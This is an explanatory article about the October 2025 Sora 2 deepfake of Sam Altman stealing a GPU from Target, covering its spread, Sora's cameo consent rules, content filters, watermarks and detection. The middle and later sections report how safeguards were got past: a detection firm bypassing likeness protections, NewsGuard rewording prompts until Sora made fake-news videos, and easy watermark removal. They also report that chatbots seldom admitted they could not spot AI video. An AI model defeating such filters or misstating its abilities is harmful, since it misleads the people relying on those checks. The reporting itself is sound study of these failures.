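# The Sora 2 deepfakes of Sam Altman stealing GPUs from Target (October 2025)

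## What did the clip show, who made it and how did it spread?

In the first days of October 2025, a short video that looked like security-camera footage spread online. It showed Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, trying to steal a computer part from a branch of the American retail chain Target. The video was a deepfake, which is a realistic AI-made video, image or audio recording of a real person doing or saying something they did not. An OpenAI employee had made it with Sora 2, a model that generated short videos with synchronized sound from a written prompt.

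OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025. Its first Sora model, from February 2024, produced silent clips, according to The California Tech's *The ‘Wild West of the Internet’ Returns* (2025). Sora 2 added dialogue and sound effects and followed the laws of physics more closely. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Sora 2 is here* (2025), gives the example of a missed basketball shot. In Sora 2 the ball would bounce off the backboard, while an older model might have moved it to the hoop. On the same day OpenAI launched the Sora app, a social app for the iPhone in which every video was AI-generated. O'Brien's *OpenAI says it’s worried about ‘doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds’* (2025) described it as an attempt to attract people who watch short videos on TikTok and YouTube. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* reported on launch day that the app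 was invitation-only and at first limited to the United States and Canada, and that clips lasted up to ten seconds. Users could also record their face and voice once, as a "cameo", for Sora to insert into videos. Altman let anyone on the app use his, an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to Gizmodo (2025). OpenAI closed the app on 26 April 2026.

The computer part in the clip was a GPU, or graphics processing unit, a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Gamers buy GPUs, mounted on graphics cards, to draw images on their screens. AI companies buy far more of them to train and run models. Running a trained model to produce an answer, an image or a video is called inference. OpenAI's servers used inference to generate every Sora video. The California Tech wrote that they did this mainly with Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips.

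### The theft and the joke

PC Gamer's *Apparently the most popular clip on OpenAI's new AI video app Sora* (2025) describes the Target clip most fully. The video imitates surveillance footage and shows a fake Altman taking goods from a display of graphics cards. He then tries to leave the store with a boxed GPU, and *OpenAI's Sora 2 Generates Realistic Videos of People Shoplifting* (Tangermann, 2025) adds that a security guard stops him. Still holding the card, the fake Altman pleads, "Please, I really need this for Sora inference—this video is too good."

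The lettering shows that the clip is fake. The sign on the display reads "gratics cards", and the guard's shirt has wobbly shapes instead of words. Sora 2 could produce a face, a voice and a struggle over a box, but it still had trouble with text. PC Gamer found that somewhat reassuring. Viewers on X, the social network where most outsiders saw the clip, seem to have paid less attention to the spelling. Primetimer (2025) reported that they were struck by how real the clip looked.

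The joke depends on OpenAI's shortage of chips. When the company released GPT-4.5 in early 2025, Altman said it was out of GPUs and waiting for tens of thousands more, according to *OpenAI Has "Run Out of GPUs"*, T0@st's report for the hardware site TechPowerUp. About a week before the Sora launch, Nvidia had announced a $100 billion partnership with OpenAI, which Tangermann took to be the target of the joke. PC Gamer put the order at 10 gigawatts of Nvidia chips, meaning they would draw roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. The magazine also noted that Nvidia was one of the investors whose money would pay for the chips.

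So the clip has a man with a claim on a good part of the world's supply of AI chips shoplifting a single one. It is also circular, since he wants the card in order to run the model that is producing him. (A card off a shop shelf would have been of little use for that, which is perhaps part of the fun.)

The clip's premise, that OpenAI was short of computing power for Sora, was largely true. When a reporter for The Verge first tried to make a video of herself in the app, it was under "heavy load" and she had to come back later (Field, 3 October 2025, *I've fallen into Sora's slippery slop*). OpenAI's only stated plan for making money from the app was to charge for extra videos if demand exceeded the available computing power. A week after the launch, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, Altman said it was "brutally difficult to have enough infrastructure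 in place to serve the demand". He added that a lot of people were using Sora to make funny memes for three friends, and that no advertising model could cover the cost of that.

### A joke from inside the company

Many retellings give the impression that a member of the public used Sora 2 to make the clip. Gizmodo attributed it to "one user", and Primetimer to an X user whose account it named. Even PC Gamer, which had correct information about the clip's origin, opened its article by describing the "userbase" as taking control of Altman's likeness.

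Gabriel Petersson, who worked on Sora at OpenAI, made the clip. The credits in OpenAI's launch announcement list him among the Sora 2 researchers. Tangermann identified him as a Sora developer, as did PetaPixel's *People Are Making AI Videos of Sam Altman Stealing Content* (2025). OpenAI had opened the app to its whole staff a week before the public launch on 30 September, so employees had already had days of practice at putting one another into videos.

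The clip is weak evidence of how strangers would use a famous person's face, because an employee made it to tease his boss with a product they were both trying to promote. It is still good evidence of what the model would produce on request, which is what worried people.

Petersson posted the clip on X on 30 September with the caption "cctv footage of sam stealing gpus at target for sora inference". In the same post, he wrote that he had the most liked video on Sora 2 "right now" and would enjoy the "short moment while it lasts". Much of the coverage relied on this post to describe the Target clip as the most popular video on the app. Petersson gave no number of likes. PC Gamer cited him and said the clip was "reportedly" the most popular, while Gizmodo called this a claim.

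Other reports list the clip among Sora's most popular videos without ranking it first. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Everything is fake on Silicon Valley's hottest new social network*, a reprint of The Washington Post's account of the app's first 24 hours, opens with security footage of a famous tech CEO shoplifting and lists it among the most popular videos on the app. NBC News Clone's *Pikachu at war and Mario on the street*, adapted from an NBC News report, also lists the Target theft among the most popular creations of the first day.

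Petersson may well have been right, for an afternoon, that his video was the most liked on Sora, but the app's early users were an unusual audience. Three days in, Field found a feed made up mostly of OpenAI employees parodying themselves and their company, and had a hard time finding anything else. The proportion of insiders was almost certainly no lower on launch day, and a joke about inference and GPU shortages suited them well.

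### From the feed to X to the press

The clip first appeared in the app's feed, which only people with an invitation could see. Petersson posted it on X the same day, and other accounts picked it up on 1 October. A user named Min Choi put it first in a list of "insane" new videos marked "100% AI", and BGR's *16 Mind-Blowing Sora 2 Videos Show How Advanced OpenAI's New Model Is* (2025) included that post in a round-up. Another user, whose post PetaPixel reproduced, marvelled at the footage's realism and asked whether this was the future of AI crime. All three captions identified the clip as AI output, and everyone in this chain shared it as a demonstration of Sora 2 rather than as footage of a real arrest.

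PC Gamer, Gizmodo and NBC News all covered the clip within about a day of the launch, and PetaPixel followed on 2 October with an article about the various Altman theft videos. On 3 October Field listed Altman "stealing GPUs on CCTV" among the videos in the feed. The New York Times reported the same day that people were using Sora 2 to make far more inflammatory fakes, including videos of ballot fraud and explosions. Less than a week after the clip appeared, VICE's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 AI Image Maker Is Already Generating Chaos* took up the Times story, illustrated with a still from the Target clip credited to Petersson's X account. The article asked readers to put the "amusing video" aside and think about the other fakes.

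It is hard to say how many people saw the clip in the app itself, but the download figures give a rough upper limit. Platformer's *What everyone is saying about Sora* cited outside estimates of around 164,000 downloads in the first two days, enough for third place in the US App Store on 2 October. Sora was the top free app by the next day. On 9 October Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, announced that it had passed one million downloads in under five days, faster than ChatGPT, as Engadget's *OpenAI's TikTok of AI slop hit one million downloads faster than ChatGPT* reported. TechCrunch used app-tracking data to estimate a much lower 627,000 for the first seven days, a figure that BGR's *Sora Reaches 1M Downloads On iPhone Faster Than ChatGPT* (2025) reported alongside OpenAI's. The two figures conflict, and OpenAI was better placed to count downloads.

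By either figure, the audience inside the app was small when the Target clip was new. Anyone could download Sora, but they needed an invitation to use it. Most people who saw the clip therefore probably saw it on X or in a news article, rather than in Sora's feed, where everything else was fake too.

### The other Altman clips

The Target clip was one of many Sora 2 videos of Altman. OpenAI had set the example with a launch video made entirely in Sora 2, in which a synthetic Altman presented the product from a studio, a neon forest and a race between oversized ducks. Altman told Stratechery that in the first few days more than 30 per cent of the app's active users were making videos as well as watching them. His was one of the few famous faces they were free to use. Landymore (2025), in *Sora 2 Is Generating Videos That Brutally Mock Sam Altman*, found accounts on X devoted to collecting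 videos of him.

According to PetaPixel, a number of videos of Altman stealing GPUs appeared on the app straight away, so some people who remember "the" shoplifting video may have seen a different one. In another video he steals Nvidia GPUs from Pikachu, the Pokémon character, and in another he begs for them through someone's doorbell camera. The thief was not always Altman. When the reporter for 404 Media's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Copyright Infringement Machine Features Nazi SpongeBobs and Criminal Pikachus* opened the app, the first thing they saw was Pikachu stealing from a CVS pharmacy.

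The best known of the other clips shows Altman stealing drawings from Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation house. NDTV (2025) describes him snatching a sheet of paper and running, with the studio's co-founder Hayao Miyazaki chasing after him. Altman shouts, "Free art, baby!" This joke is more pointed than the Target one. Earlier in 2025, ChatGPT users had flooded social media with selfies redrawn in the Ghibli style, and many artists accuse OpenAI of training its models on their work without permission, a practice the company defends as fair use. Another clip shows Altman standing in front of a field of bounding Pokémon and saying he hopes Nintendo will not sue.

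Many of the other clips were silly. Altman appeared in a cat suit at the office, as a singing head in a toilet (after the web series *Skibidi Toilet*), and as a patient whose doctor was also Sam Altman. A more elaborate clip made him the overlord of a *Hunger Games*-style arena where contestants fought over "a single bowl of slop" (the usual insult for low-grade AI content). Some were nastier. When OpenAI announced the app's closure in 2026, Sherwood News recalled a flood of videos of Altman shoplifting on security cameras and of him dressed as a Nazi.

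Altman responded publicly on Wednesday 1 October, the day after the launch. He wrote that watching a feed full of memes of himself was "way less strange" than he had expected, and added, "Not sure what to make of this." He was referring to the memes in general, not the Target clip specifically. He had also shared a slapstick video by one of his engineers in which the two of them race to get to the Sora launch on time. Landymore thought that Altman had almost certainly known what was coming, and pointed out that he could have kept his likeness out of it.

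## How did Sora's likeness rules allow a video of Altman committing a crime?

Altman had agreed to appear in strangers' videos, and none of OpenAI's published rules clearly prohibited showing a consenting person committing a non-violent crime. The rules fairly tightly controlled who could use a person's face, but placed far fewer limits on what those users could do with it.

### How a cameo worked

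To create a cameo, users recorded themselves in the iPhone app, turning their heads in different directions and speaking a specific sequence of numbers (Field, 2025, *OpenAI made a TikTok for deepfakes*). The recording also served as an identity check, since someone with only a photograph of Altman could not produce it. Even this small amount of material gave Platformer's reporter a surprisingly good copy of his face and body, although the voice sounded like him only some of the time (*OpenAI launches a social network*).

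OpenAI meant this to be the only way to put a living person into a video. At launch the app rejected all uploaded videos and, Axios reported, photos with people in them. But according to *OpenAI's Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes* (Ostrovsky, 2025), the deepfake-detection company Reality Defender said it had bypassed the safeguards for every well-known person it tried. OpenAI replied that it was continually strengthening them.

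The owner of a cameo then chose who could use it. ForkLog's *Users Flood Sora with Sam Altman Deepfakes* lists the four settings: "only me", "people I approve", "mutual followers" and "everyone". Altman chose "everyone", so Petersson could make the Target clip without further permission, as could anyone else with an invitation to the app.

According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), cameo owners could always see videos that included them, even other users' unposted drafts. They could delete or report any of these videos and withdraw someone's access to their cameo at any time. OpenAI employees told Field that this made users "co-owners" of the cameos.

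Axios reported that owners could also approve a video, but the employees described approval before posting only as something they might add later. An owner could therefore react to a video only after somebody had made it. That was probably enough for a person with few friends on the app, but Altman would have had to look through a very large number of videos.

The right to delete also applied only within the app. Users could download a published video and post it anywhere, and OpenAI could mark the file but could not remove the copies. According to a later OpenAI page, *Characters*, users could not download drafts containing someone else's likeness, which gave that person a little time. If Altman had deleted the Target clip from Sora on the evening of the launch, the copies on X would have stayed up.

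### The clip and the filters

OpenAI described the rest of its safeguards in its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), a six-page document from launch day. A system card explains a model's risks and how the developer has addressed them.

Sora 2's first safeguard blocked text prompts for public figures and also blocked other real people, except users who had consented through a cameo. Without that exception, a request for Altman should have failed. OpenAI made no such exception for outside developers, who could use the model in their own software through an API. *Sora 2 API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes restrictions that rule out real people altogether, which would have blocked the Target clip.

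Next, automated filters called classifiers checked whether the user's text and any image were allowed before Sora generated anything. If the prompt passed, a second set of filters checked the finished video, including its frames, a transcript of the speech and a written description of the scene, in case a harmless-sounding prompt had produced something harmful. One of these filters was a "reasoning monitor", a separate AI model that OpenAI had trained to apply its content policies.

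OpenAI ran videos of real people through extra classifiers to detect non-consensual nudity or "racy" material, graphic violence, and output usable for "certain fraudulent purposes". It did not specify those purposes.

The Target clip contained very little that these filters would have blocked. The theft involves no nudity or blood, and nobody asks the viewer for money or a password. The fraud check is the closest match, but it was more likely meant to detect a fake Altman recommending an investment than one shoplifting. A general ban on theft scenes would also have blocked a lot of ordinary comedy and crime drama.

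This is an inference from the published rules, because OpenAI did not publish the classifiers or their decisions about particular videos. The inference is also less certain because Petersson worked at OpenAI and may have made the clip before launch, possibly under looser filters than the public got.

Other users' videos suggest that the inference is right, though. 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2's New Guardrails* mentions videos of Altman shoplifting as typical of the app's first days. The boxer and internet personality Jake Paul also opened his cameo to other users, and Scientific American's *Jake Paul's Sora Stunt Previews Risks and Rewards of a Deepfake Marketplace* describes clips of him shoplifting from a Taco Bell and holding up a 7-Eleven. By 10 October OpenAI had tightened the filters and celebrity videos had become harder to make. Prompts for videos of someone being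 arrested still worked, according to Michigan Public's *Sora gives deepfakes 'a publicist and a distribution deal.'* (2025).

OpenAI also had broader written policies against defaming people and misleading others through impersonation or fraud. A video of a fake theft could break them, depending on facts outside the video. Petersson posted his clip as a joke, with a caption about inference, but it would have been an accusation if somebody had sent it to Target's security department. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that some deceptive content is "highly contextual" and hard for classifiers to detect. For such cases, it relied on user reports, human reviewers and marks identifying videos as coming from Sora.

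### What OpenAI tested

The system card also includes test results for Sora 2's safety filters. OpenAI ran thousands of adversarial prompts, written to get forbidden material out of the model, through a version of Sora 2 that did not refuse requests. It graded the videos and measured how the filters handled them. The first column of figures below is the share of unsafe videos that the filters blocked. The second is the share of harmless videos that they let through.

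| Category | Unsafe videos blocked | Harmless videos allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% |
| Nudity and sexual content, likeness used | 98.40% | 97.60% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% |
| Nudity and sexual content, no likeness used | 96.04% | 96.20% |
| Political persuasion that broke the rules | 95.52% | 98.67% |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 97.00% |

The output filters missed about one in twenty of the unsafe violent videos and about one in sixty of the sexual videos that used a likeness. These failure rates are probably higher than in normal use, because the prompts were deliberately difficult and the figures do not account for what the prompt filters would have blocked beforehand. The card also does not give the number of prompts in each category, so it is hard to know how precise the rates are.

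The table has no row for fraud, harassment or false depictions of crime. OpenAI's red-teamers, the outside testers who try to break a model's safeguards, tested "wrongdoing" and the use of people's likenesses. OpenAI used their findings in its prompt filters, blocklists and classifier settings, but published no score for either subject. A reader of the card cannot tell how often Sora would show a real person committing a crime, or whether OpenAI would have counted that as a failure.

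These tests probably would not have counted a video like the Target clip as bad if the person shown had an open cameo. If so, the clip was harmless by the standard of these tests and the filters were right to allow it, so it was not one of the few per cent of bad videos they missed.

### Consenting to a face and consenting to a video

Sora's "everyone" setting recorded that a person had agreed to appear in other people's videos, but not whether they agreed to each video. Sora's filters and the person's own vigilance had to catch any video that the person would not have agreed to.

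The YouTuber Justine Ezarik, known as iJustine, ran into this problem within hours of the public launch. She wrote on Sora that her face was "open to anyone" who wanted to make a video with her, "so don't abuse it". The app let her open her likeness to everyone but had no setting to rule out abusive uses. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that an account called "JustineLover" soon posted a series of clips in which sticky white liquid splattered her. The sexual meaning was obvious to a human viewer, but a filter looking for nudity may have found none.

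The account later disappeared from the app. Ezarik wrote that she was glad it had gone before it showed up in her feed, and that she monitors her cameo and deletes "anything that crosses a line". The outcome was tolerable, but she apparently had not seen the clips, although she had a right to, and she had taken on moderation work that she could do only after clips were made.

Altman's open cameo also let users make videos worse than the shoplifting one. In *83% Fear AI Video Manipulation Following Sora's Launch*, Copyleaks, which sells AI-detection software, refers to racist deepfakes of celebrities it had found among users' Sora videos. In some of them, Altman and the billionaire Mark Cuban seemed to shout racial slurs, according to *Sora users trick platform into creating racist celeb videos*. The filters clearly failed here, unlike in the Target clip, because they were supposed to block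 hateful language and checked transcripts of the speech. Cuban responded that he tries "to go through and delete them".

Jake Paul seemed to enjoy his own deepfakes, many of which showed him putting on makeup. On 8 October he posted a TikTok in which he clumsily applied makeup while threatening to sue anyone who spread videos of him doing things he would never do. The next day he announced that he was an OpenAI investor and that videos of him had drawn more than a billion views in six days. The two men best known for committing crimes in Sora videos were therefore the head of OpenAI and one of its investors. Their good humour is poor evidence of how a teacher or a shop assistant would feel about appearing in the same video. Scientific American noted that a person could consent to being duplicated and still be harmed by malicious prompts or selective editing.

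### How the rules changed

OpenAI began giving owners more control over their cameos within a week. Until then, 9to5Mac wrote, they had "almost no control" over what others did with them. On 5 October Bill Peebles announced that owners could now write restrictions in plain language, such as barring their cameo from political videos or from saying a particular word.

Altman explained the change to reporters the next day. *OpenAI wasn't expecting Sora's copyright drama* (Field, 2025) reports that he was surprised users had "in-between" feelings about their cameos. He had expected people either to want a public cameo or not to want one, but many were happy to let strangers use their faces as long as the videos didn't make them say anything offensive. His surprise is a little odd, because Ezarik had stated the same position on the first day.

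With the new tool, an owner could presumably have asked Sora not to show them breaking the law, but this would have worked only if they thought of it beforehand and the model followed the instruction. OpenAI later added an optional "strict mode" for people who did not want to write a list of restrictions. It limited changes to a person's appearance and kept them out of embarrassing situations, which should include shoplifting. According to OpenAI, strict mode applied tighter limits to users whom the owner did not follow, so a colleague like Petersson might well have been exempt from those limits.

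OpenAI treated dead people differently, since they could not record a cameo. "We do allow the generation of historical figures," the company told PCMag, as quoted in Slashdot's *Sora's Controls Don't Block All Deepfakes or Copyright Infringements*. Users made videos of Princess Diana and John F. Kennedy without anyone's consent. They also made fakes of Martin Luther King Jr., including some of him stealing from a grocery store, as Michigan Public (2025) reported. Those videos had roughly the same plot as the Target clip, but King had no say in the use of his likeness.

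After King's daughter Bernice King objected, OpenAI paused videos of him in mid-October. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*, reported that OpenAI and the King estate acknowledged free speech interests in depicting historical figures in a joint statement, but said that public figures and their families should ultimately control their likenesses. Sora's rules excluded living people by default, at least on paper. Dead people could appear until a representative of their estate asked OpenAI to exclude them. According to *Forgiveness Before Permission*, OpenAI also strengthened its safeguards for living people after criticism from celebrities such as the actor Bryan Cranston.

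In March 2026 OpenAI loosened one of the original limits. Its *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), dated 23 March, allowed users to turn photos of family and friends into videos if they attested that the people in the photos had consented. OpenAI promised stricter filters for these videos than for cameos, which it had renamed "characters", and even stricter ones for images of children.

Even so, this was a large change in how the app handled consent. Altman had to record himself before anyone could put him in a video, but under the new policy a friend could supply both a person's picture and their consent. The page includes a guarantee that people who had made a character of themselves could see every video of them, including drafts. It has no such guarantee for people in photos, who might not have had the app at all.

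### Why OpenAI closed Sora

On 24 March 2026, the day after the policy was published, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. The app and website shut on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* lists 24 September as the end date for the API.

The reported reasons for Sora's shutdown were mostly about computing power and priorities. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora was using a significant amount of computing power while all the leading AI companies were short of it. OpenAI wanted to concentrate on business products as competition from Anthropic and Google increased. In Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, a spokesperson cited focus and growing demand for computing power, and said the research team would work on simulating the physical world for robotics.

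Money and quality may also have mattered. The Sora team had proposed a new model for making videos inside ChatGPT, and *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* attributes the decision to abandon video to the high cost of training it. By then Sora 2 Pro, the higher-end version of Sora 2, ranked 19th on a leading ranking of video generators. In July, *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) again gave computing power as the reason for the closure.

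OpenAI did not list likeness misuse among its reasons for closing Sora, and none of these reports gives it as a reason. AP's (2026) story on the closure mentioned that the app had "raised alarms in Hollywood and elsewhere", but only as background. The complaints may have made Sora easier to give up, since every new safeguard needed staff and attention, but there is no direct evidence for that. The available evidence suggests that OpenAI closed Sora because of the chip shortage that Petersson had joked about in the Target clip.

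## How could a viewer tell that the footage was fake?

At launch, OpenAI promised three ways to identify a video as coming from Sora: a visible watermark, C2PA metadata inside the file, and search tools that only OpenAI could use. Someone who came across the Target clip on X could have relied only on the watermark, and it is not certain that the clip had one.

### The visible watermark

The watermark was a small cloud with cartoon eyes beside the word "Sora", and it moved around the frame. Vice found it more opaque than most watermarks and "not easy to miss". It was part of the picture, so viewers could see it without software, and it stayed when someone re-encoded or reposted the video. Gizmodo pointed out that people could crop it out, although they would lose much of the picture because the mark moved.

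Viewers had to know what Sora was for the watermark to tell them the footage was fake. A poster in *How to remove Sora 2 watermark?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, said the people they had asked either didn't recognise the mark or thought it was a video editor's logo.

OpenAI described its rule for the watermark differently in different places:

| Date | Source | Where the watermark appears |
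|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | OpenAI, launch statement | On "all outputs" at launch |
| 30 September 2025 | OpenAI, system card | On videos downloaded from the website or app |
| 1 October 2025 | OpenAI release, quoted by Field | May be missing in some ChatGPT Pro uses on the web, "except when real people are depicted" |
| 23 March 2026 | OpenAI, safety page | On "many outputs", and always on shared videos made from photos of people |

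"All outputs" was too broad from the start, since OpenAI's release made an exception for ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive personal subscription. That exception did not cover videos of real people, so a downloaded video of Altman should have kept its mark whichever plan the user had.

Around 11 October, users began to report that watermarks had disappeared. According to Roboin Blog's *OpenAI removes watermarks from Sora-generated videos* (2025), the change affected videos that Pro subscribers had made from text, including old ones. Videos made from images still had watermarks, as did those from the cheaper Plus plan. The blog found no announcement from OpenAI. The reports fit the exception in the launch release, and The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) cites company documentation that allowed some Pro downloads without watermarks, so OpenAI was probably starting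 to apply an existing rule. Roboin Blog does not mention whether videos of real people also lost their watermarks, which would have broken that rule.

Within about a week of Sora 2's launch, anyone could remove the watermark without a subscription. 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* tested three removal websites, and all three removed the mark seamlessly in seconds. The test was small and judged by eye, but it showed that removal took no skill.

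Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies manipulated images, told 404 Media that watermark removal was "predictable". He said people had released removal services within hours of earlier AI models coming out. He thought OpenAI was fairly good at adding safeguards, but expected somebody else to release a similar model without them. Neither he nor Rachel Tobac, who runs SocialProof Security, saw easy removal as a reason to give up on watermarks, which Tobac called "the bare minimum".

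On 6 October, Altman told reporters that people were "already finding ways to remove" the watermark, and Bill Peebles said his team at OpenAI was working to make it clearer, as Field reported.

### Did the Target clip have a watermark?

PC Gamer wrote in its article on the clip that Sora 2 videos "don't feature any watermarks". At about the same time, an OpenAI spokesperson told Gizmodo that they did. PC Gamer was wrong about Sora 2 videos in general, because Vice described their small cloud watermark within days.

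The magazine may still have been right about this video. Its writer embedded Petersson's post and noticed the garbled lettering in the clip, so would probably also have noticed a moving watermark of a cloud with eyes. This makes it somewhat more likely that the copy on X was unmarked, but it doesn't settle the question. Gizmodo and PetaPixel reproduced the same post without mentioning whether the clip had a watermark.

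If the clip was unmarked, the Pro exception does not explain it, because Altman is a real person. Petersson worked at OpenAI, which had given its staff the app early, so he may have had an internal copy without the mark. OpenAI seems to have had unmarked videos of its own, since the forum poster noticed that those on its YouTube channel had no watermark. Another user in the same thread reported that some ordinary downloads were unmarked too, although the post is undated and nobody from OpenAI confirmed it. Someone may also have cropped the clip.

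The clip may instead have had a watermark that PC Gamer overlooked. The article also discusses OpenAI's promotional videos, and its writer may have generalised from those.

### Metadata and internal tracing

C2PA stands for the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group that oversees the standard. The software that creates a file attaches a record of how it was made, and the company behind the software signs the record cryptographically. Anyone can then open the file in a checking program, which shows the record and tests whether the signature still matches. Nobody can alter the record unnoticed, which is all that the standard's supporters can mean when they call it tamperproof, because it is easy to delete. Many programs drop the record when they crop or re-encode a video, and the file then looks like any file that never had one.

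In October 2025 The Washington Post generated a video with Sora and confirmed that the record attached to it included the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI". The newspaper then posted the video to eight platforms, including X, using the default settings. All eight removed the record. Only YouTube labeled the video, with the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers had to click to read.

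Some Sora videos may never have contained C2PA metadata, although OpenAI had promised it on every video. One user checked downloaded videos with the standard's official tools and found the metadata only in those without the visible watermark, which were available only with a Pro subscription. The user had tested only downloads from the website on a Windows computer, claimed no expertise in security, and did not think the gap very dangerous because the metadata was so easy to erase. The Post's video did contain the metadata, but the newspaper did not say which plan it had used or whether the file also had a visible watermark, so the two results may be compatible. In a statement for WBUR's *Can we even trust videos anymore?*, OpenAI repeated that downloaded videos had both the watermark and the metadata.

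If the user was right, a watermarked copy of the Target clip would have had no metadata even before Petersson posted it.

The third signal came from OpenAI's internal search tools, which could trace an image or a stretch of audio back to a Sora video. It was harder to remove because it did not depend on anything attached to the file. In principle, such a search can still find a match after somebody has cropped, compressed or reposted the video, because enough of the picture and sound remains. OpenAI claimed "high accuracy" for the tools but gave no figures, and outsiders could not check the claim because they had no access.

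It is unclear whether the tools still work. OpenAI said in its closure notice that it would delete users' data after any final export period. If it also deletes the records that the tools search, it may no longer be able to trace the Target clip.

### Tests with and without the watermark

Chatbots were poor at recognising Sora videos once the watermark was removed. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, tested three of them for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. They made 20 Sora videos based on false claims, and a copy of each without the watermark. They asked each chatbot "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about every video, or 40 prompts per chatbot for each version, and counted refusals to answer as failures.

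| Chatbot | Failed with watermark | Failed without watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 30% | 95% |
| ChatGPT | 7.5% | 92.5% |
| Gemini | 0% | 78% |

In one of its failures, Grok misunderstood the watermark on a fake report about fighter jets and attributed the report to "Sora News", which does not exist. An OpenAI spokesperson told NewsGuard that ChatGPT cannot determine whether content is AI-generated, but ChatGPT's answers mentioned this limitation in only 2.5 per cent of the tests. The results apply to the chatbot versions available at the time, which The Decoder presumed to be Grok 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

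Academic tests also found that some AI models relied heavily on the watermark. *VideoASMR-Bench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on close-up videos of actions such as cutting and brushing, which people watch for their soothing sounds. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged more than 95 per cent of the Sora 2 videos as fake when they had the watermark, and 25 per cent when they did not. GPT-4o flagged hardly any in either case, so it apparently did not use the watermark.

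Specialised detectors depended less on the watermark. *RobustSora* (Wang, Liu and Sun, 2025) tested ten detection models on 6,500 real and AI-generated videos. Removing the watermarks reduced the share of AI videos that the models caught by 3.7 to 9.4 percentage points, and by 11 to 14 points for Sora 2 videos. To check whether damage from the removal had confused the detectors, the researchers also altered an unmarked patch of the same size, which changed the results by two points at most. Even with the watermarks in place, the best model classified only 82 per cent of all videos correctly.

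The same researchers then put Sora 2's watermark on real videos, and eight of the ten models lost between 6.4 and 9 points of accuracy on them. Roboin Blog had reported in October that tools for adding Sora watermarks to ordinary videos were already online. The watermark, a cloud with eyes, is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that a video is fake.

There is less evidence about human viewers. Ten people judged videos for *VideoASMR-Bench* and were right 87.5 per cent of the time on average, well ahead of the best AI model at about 71 per cent. But the test covered four video generators other than Sora 2, and the judges knew they had to separate real videos from fakes. People scrolling through a feed are less careful. Tobac gave 404 Media the example of an AI-generated video in which a woman on the subway proposes to a stranger. One unmarked copy got almost five million likes on TikTok,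 and many commenters wrote that they had believed it.

Viewers could not rely on platforms to label AI videos. In 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, published 516 posts of AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled 169 of them. Indicator ran a second audit, dated to March 2026 by IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, with more than 200 items. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third and Instagram 15 of 105. Both audits mixed images with videos and used several companies' AI tools, so neither measured how often platforms labelled Sora videos. Neither covered X, where most outsiders saw the Target clip.

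### Checking a repost of the Target clip

For someone who saw a stranger's repost of the clip on X on 1 October 2025, the caption was the easiest thing to check. The repost that PetaPixel reproduced had a Sora hashtag, so anyone who knew the name could have told that the footage was fake. But the next person to copy the video could have left out the caption and hashtag.

A viewer could have looked for Sora's moving cloud watermark. A forged watermark was unlikely on the app's second day, so seeing one would have been close to conclusive evidence that the footage was fake. Not seeing one would have done very little to show that the footage was real.

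A C2PA checker would probably have found nothing in the video, since X stripped the C2PA data from the Post's test video later that month. It would also find nothing in most genuine security footage. Asking Grok, X's own chatbot, might have misled the viewer. NewsGuard tested Grok with the question "is this real" because that is how X users most commonly ask it, and Grok nearly always failed to identify unmarked videos as fake.

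The clip's content gave more useful clues, since a sign is misspelt and the thief mentions Sora by name in his excuse. Searching for Altman's name and Target would have led a viewer who still had doubts to Petersson's original post or the early news articles. This would have worked even for a copy with no watermark, metadata or caption, because Petersson had posted the joke under his own name.

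## How serious is the risk that people are framed with fake footage?

The risk is real, but so far there are few documented cases of anyone using an AI video to accuse a named person of a crime. The Target clip also raised the fear that if anybody can fake security footage, a guilty person can dismiss real footage as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. A related fear it raised is that people may come to distrust video in general. The evidence for each fear differs, and much of it is anecdotal.

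### An innocent person shown committing a crime

Washington Post reporter Drew Harwell voiced this fear on Bluesky soon after the clip appeared, writing that OpenAI employees were very excited about how well their tool faked people committing crimes and "have definitely thought through all the implications of this". Tangermann, who quoted the post, thought the clip pointed to a future in which anyone could easily be framed.

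NewsGuard ran the best-known test of how readily Sora 2 would fake an event. On 14 October 2025, two of its analysts asked Sora for a video of each of 20 false claims that had recently spread online, rewording the prompt up to twice if Sora refused. *OpenAI’s Sora* (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025) reports that they got a video for 16 of the claims, 11 of them at the first attempt. One showed immigration officers detaining a toddler, and another showed a Moldovan election official destroying ballots. Sora refused the other four claims, including one that the National Guard had pepper-sprayed protesters, and the analysts could not tell why it refused only those.

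NewsGuard tested only 20 claims, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 90 per cent. Dan Kennedy, a journalism professor at Northeastern University, told TechNewsWorld that he didn't see why anyone would be surprised, since making fake videos is what Sora 2 is for. The test is also weak evidence about framing, because NewsGuard left out claims about named public officials and most of the videos were fake news broadcasts with an invented presenter. It showed that Sora would fake an event, but framing someone also requires showing that person's face, which Sora was supposed to refuse to do without a cameo.

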